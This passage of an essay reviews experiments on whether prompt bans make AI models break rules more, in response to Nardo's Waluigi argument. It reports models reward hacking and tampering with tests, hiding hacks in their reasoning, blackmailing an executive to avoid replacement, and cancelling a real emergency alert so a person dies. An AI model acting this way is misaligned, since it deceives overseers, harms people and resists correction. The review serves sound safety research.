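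They report a rate of zero for the ban itself, but this is misleading because they excluded from the analysis outputs that named a forbidden concept. They kept 375 of 408 outputs for the named ban and 380 for a ban that only described the concept. Even if every missing output contained the concept, the rates would be about 8% and 7%, slightly below the no-rule baseline. Naming the concept in the ban thus made little difference. But none of their prompts mentioned the concept only in passing. "Include white bear" is a request, so its 48.3% rate may reflect priming as well as obedience.

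The permitted outputs were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it, by 0.012 on a similarity score that averaged about 0.28. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage from the suppressed idea. But the shift may come from having any ban in the prompt, because forbidding something unrelated raised the average score by twice as much, although some of those outputs named the concept.

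A model can also represent a word internally without being about to write it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models copied out a sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word while doing so. Most models still represented the word more strongly than chance when told not to think about it. In the Claude 3 models, this representation lasted until the final layer, where it could affect the output, but in the newer Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. The experiment also included passing mentions, such as "I don't often think about" the word. It measured only internal activity, not whether the model used the word.

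Even the full four-prompt comparison would test only part of Nardo's argument. A request to fill a gap or describe the Arctic involves no community that habitually breaks rules, no plot in which a ban could foreshadow anything, and hardly any character who might resent the ban. If a forbidden word became more likely in such a prompt, priming would be a natural explanation, and the result would not show that the model had inferred anything about a setting, plot or character. A ban that works in such a prompt might also fail in a story about a rebel.

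## Experiments with forbidden actions, and cases from deployed systems

Unlike the word tests, experiments on forbidden actions include a temptation, a motive for breaking the rule and sometimes a plot. Many study reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure. The subjects are mostly agents, meaning language models that can run programs, edit files or send emails over many steps.

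### Bans on cheating

For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzle games, including Wordle, and planted opportunities to cheat in ways that software could detect. Some prompts contained only the rules of the game, some told the model to follow the rules strictly, and some explicitly forbade hacking. Each model played 30 games with each kind of prompt. All five models hacked less often when told to follow the rules strictly, and less often still when hacking was explicitly forbidden, but the hacking did not disappear.

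The researchers also had three of the models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This fits selection inference better than narrative expectation. But a model that has cheated also remembers how, whatever it has inferred from the rules, so we can't use the result to decide between the two explanations.

A warning had a smaller effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Seven agents built prediction models from synthetic data containing a shortcut, which raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Warning agents against such shortcuts reduced reward hacking from 60.2% of runs to 54.0%, a drop of 6.2 points (95% interval: 3.0 to 9.5). GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, but each of its rates has a margin of error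 of about 10 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The prompts with and without the warning both restricted how agents could use the public test's answers, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a more specific warning to existing rules.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a short ban of the kind that a deployer might try first. Eight agents worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests. The ban defined reward hacking, told the agents to avoid it, and told them to leave a task unfinished rather than hack. In another version, the agents instead received a policy document with a long list of forbidden practices. The table gives the percentage of runs with reward hacking, out of 45 runs per model and version:

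| Model | No ban | Short ban | Policy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 42.2 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4 | 48.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
| All | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.7 |

The short ban reduced hacking in seven of the eight models, but six of the eight still hacked in some runs. The rate doubled in the other model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in any one model, and about one time in five in at least one of eight models.

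If the increase is real, mention priming doesn't explain it well. The policy document names many more forbidden practices than the short ban does, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked less when it had the document. The same objection applies to the idea that a ban on gaming the tests hints that they can be gamed. The model may instead have spent longer on the faulty tests. Its runs contained 40% more messages under the short ban, and it solved 62% of the problems instead of 49%. Gomez counts any change to a test file as hacking, even if the agent also submits a correct solution, so extra tinkering could have raised the rate.

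Gomez left out six other models because they hacked in fewer than 8% of runs without a ban. As with forbidden words, these low-baseline models would have been especially informative. The selection also makes the ban look slightly more effective than it was, because the runs used to select most models were their baseline as well. A model that happened to hack more than usual in those runs was more likely to qualify, and its rate would then tend to fall even without a ban.

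### Blackmail

Of these experiments, Anthropic's blackmail simulations most resemble a story. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 had the goal of serving American interests, and a company executive was about to replace it with a model with different goals. Claude blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Another version added three prohibitions to the system prompt: not to jeopardize human safety, not to spread people's private affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. Blackmail fell to 37%. In a similar scenario, where the model could leak military blueprints to a competitor, the same prohibitions reduced leaks from 96% to 75%.

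A rule against using private affairs as leverage clearly foreshadows blackmail in a company where an executive is having an affair. If that foreshadowing had been the rule's main effect, blackmail should not have fallen by more than half. The researchers worried that the way the scenario put its facts side by side might create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, and this was the same with and without the prohibitions. But the blackmail rate was already 96% without the rule, so the rule could hardly have raised it. An increase would have been much easier to see in the control versions, where no model resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic's figures for the prohibitions come only from scenarios with both the threat and the conflict of goals.

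In a more extreme scenario, the prompt let the model cancel emergency alerts, but only if it was certain that an alert was false. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled a genuine alert in 94% of runs, leaving a trapped executive to die. Anthropic reports no version without this restriction, so the result can't show whether the restriction raised or lowered the rate. The model's conflict with the executive clearly had a large effect. Without it, the rate was at most 1% in every model that Anthropic included in the comparison.

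A 2026 replication tested 22 models on up to five versions of the instructions. One version added safety rules, one said people would review the model's actions, one said they would not, one permitted any strategy, and one added nothing. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 0–1% of runs in every version tested. The original experiment had no such low-baseline cases, and stating the rules did not lead these models to blackmail. Still, a model that blackmails 1% of the time would produce no blackmail in 100 runs more than a third of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the scenario as a test.

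The effect of the safety rules varied widely in the other models. They reduced blackmail from 91% to 9% in GPT-4.1, but only from 94% to 73% in DeepSeek V3.2. In DeepSeek Chat, the rate went from 72% to 74%, a difference well within chance. Permission to use any strategy, including personal information, raised blackmail in Ministral 8B from 18% to 68%. Anthropic's prohibition and this permission both mention using personal information, but they moved blackmail in opposite directions. If naming the conduct were the main influence, both should have raised it.

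### Rewarding violations during training

The experiments so far don't test the key step in Nardo's argument, that a model learns from its training text to expect violations after rules. Researchers can run an exaggerated version of the test with reinforcement learning, by stating a ban in every prompt and rewarding the model for breaking it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard programming problems with tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. Every prompt described three known reward hacks, then either asked the model to hack, allowed hacking, gave no instruction, forbade hacking, or forbade it and added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. Training rewarded any program that passed the tests. All four models learned to hack under all five framings,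 and almost none of their passing programs were genuine solutions. The bans delayed hacking and modestly reduced it.

Models can therefore learn to break a rule they see in every prompt if breaking it is rewarded. But hacking did not appear sooner with the ban than without it, as it should have if the ban itself had encouraged violations. Since all the prompts described the hacks, the experiment could not measure whether the description itself primed models to hack.

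The framings had a larger effect on how openly the models cheated. Each model wrote out some reasoning before its program, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether this reasoning revealed the hack, hid it, or presented it as legitimate. The table gives the percentage of hacks that were hidden or disguised:

| Model | Hacking requested | No instruction | Hacking forbidden | Forbidden and called misaligned |
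|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 79.7 | 95.7 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.7 | 0 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

With a ban, the smaller Qwen model went from admitting almost every hack to admitting almost none. It could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when Hu and colleagues asked about them in general, but when they asked about its own use of them, it tended to say the tricks prevented reward hacking.

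This looks like Nardo's deceptive waluigi, and it fits what character inference predicts, that a rule will affect behaviour it doesn't mention, such as honesty. A simpler explanation is that reasoning that openly plans a hack is an unlikely continuation of a prompt that forbids hacking, and the training rewarded the program's test result and the format of the reasoning, not the honesty of the reasoning. Bans also can't explain all of the concealment, since the larger Qwen model concealed nearly every hack without a ban, and Llama concealed far fewer under the harsher ban than with no instruction.

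A ban worked better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or appear to solve by tampering with the files. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further training that rewarded passing the test, the model hacked in 96% of cases. When the training prompts forbade tampering, hacking stayed below 20%. But the share of puzzles the model solved honestly settled near 40% under a mild ban and fell to zero under a strict one, compared with about 78% when the researchers removed the cheating examples before training. The ban may have worked better because the model could earn rewards honestly on these puzzles, whereas Hu and colleagues used problems so hard that hacking was almost the only way to earn any.

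Khalifa and colleagues also did the reverse, telling the model to exploit the loophole during training and removing the instruction afterwards. Hacking nearly disappeared, apparently because the model had learned to hack only when asked. This matters because learning to hack can lead to other misbehavior. Khalifa and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tests later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

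These results suggest that a model learns which instructions go with hacking. A model rewarded for hacking after a request can treat the request as the cue to hack, and one rewarded for hacking after a ban might treat bans as the cue, much as Nardo supposes. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for breaking one ban and then measuring whether it breaks an unrelated rule more often when the prompt states that rule. Neither experiment included this test, so we don't know whether the effect would extend from familiar rules to new ones.

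In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments. They think that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, did not prepare it for work as an agent, and that it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from earlier text about how AIs behave. In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Training text can also show AIs acting on their principles.

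They then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The result is good evidence that expectations learned from text affect an assistant's behavior, which Nardo's argument requires. It isn't evidence that stating a rule makes violations more likely, because the researchers changed the training text, not the rules in the prompt. If anything, it suggests that developers can weaken the association between rules and violations by adding text in which AIs follow their principles.

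### Sydney and a companion app

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo supports the collapse conjecture with a list of conversations in which Bing's chatbot, Sydney, turned rude or rebellious. Nardo claims that Sydney never switched back to being polite. But the list was a collection of examples of Bing behaving badly, so it was unlikely to include conversations that stayed friendly. A commenter who had never seen a chatbot turn into a waluigi suspected that the examples of it happening quickly were cherry-picked.

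Even if Sydney never recovered, its rules may not have been the cause. Rude messages stay in the text that the model is continuing, which makes more rudeness likely with or without rules. Another commenter mentioned speculation that Bing's model had received little or no training from human feedback, which could also explain its behaviour. Nardo does not compare Sydney with the same model without the rules, which would be necessary to show that they were responsible.

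Developers also write many rules in response to something a chatbot has already done. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes an example from Lita, the researchers' companion chatbot, which exchanged messages with nine colleagues on Slack for about a month. Lita's prompt at first contained a single line telling it not to sound like a poem. During a pilot, one of the researchers found its messages too poetic and expanded the line into a list of banned expressions with examples. Someone who saw only the final prompt could correctly guess that Lita tended to be poetic, but would be wrong to conclude that the list caused it.

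The banned expressions appeared in about 1% of the messages Lita sent and in 17.4% of the notes it wrote about itself, where the ban did not apply. The notes are a poor baseline, because a chatbot is likely to write more poetically about its own character than when chatting with an office worker. But the low rate in the messages makes it unlikely that the ban backfired strongly.

The ban also covered ellipses, which still appeared in 13.0% of Lita's replies to users. Finding out whether the ban made them more or less common would require running the same chatbot with the same users and no ban.
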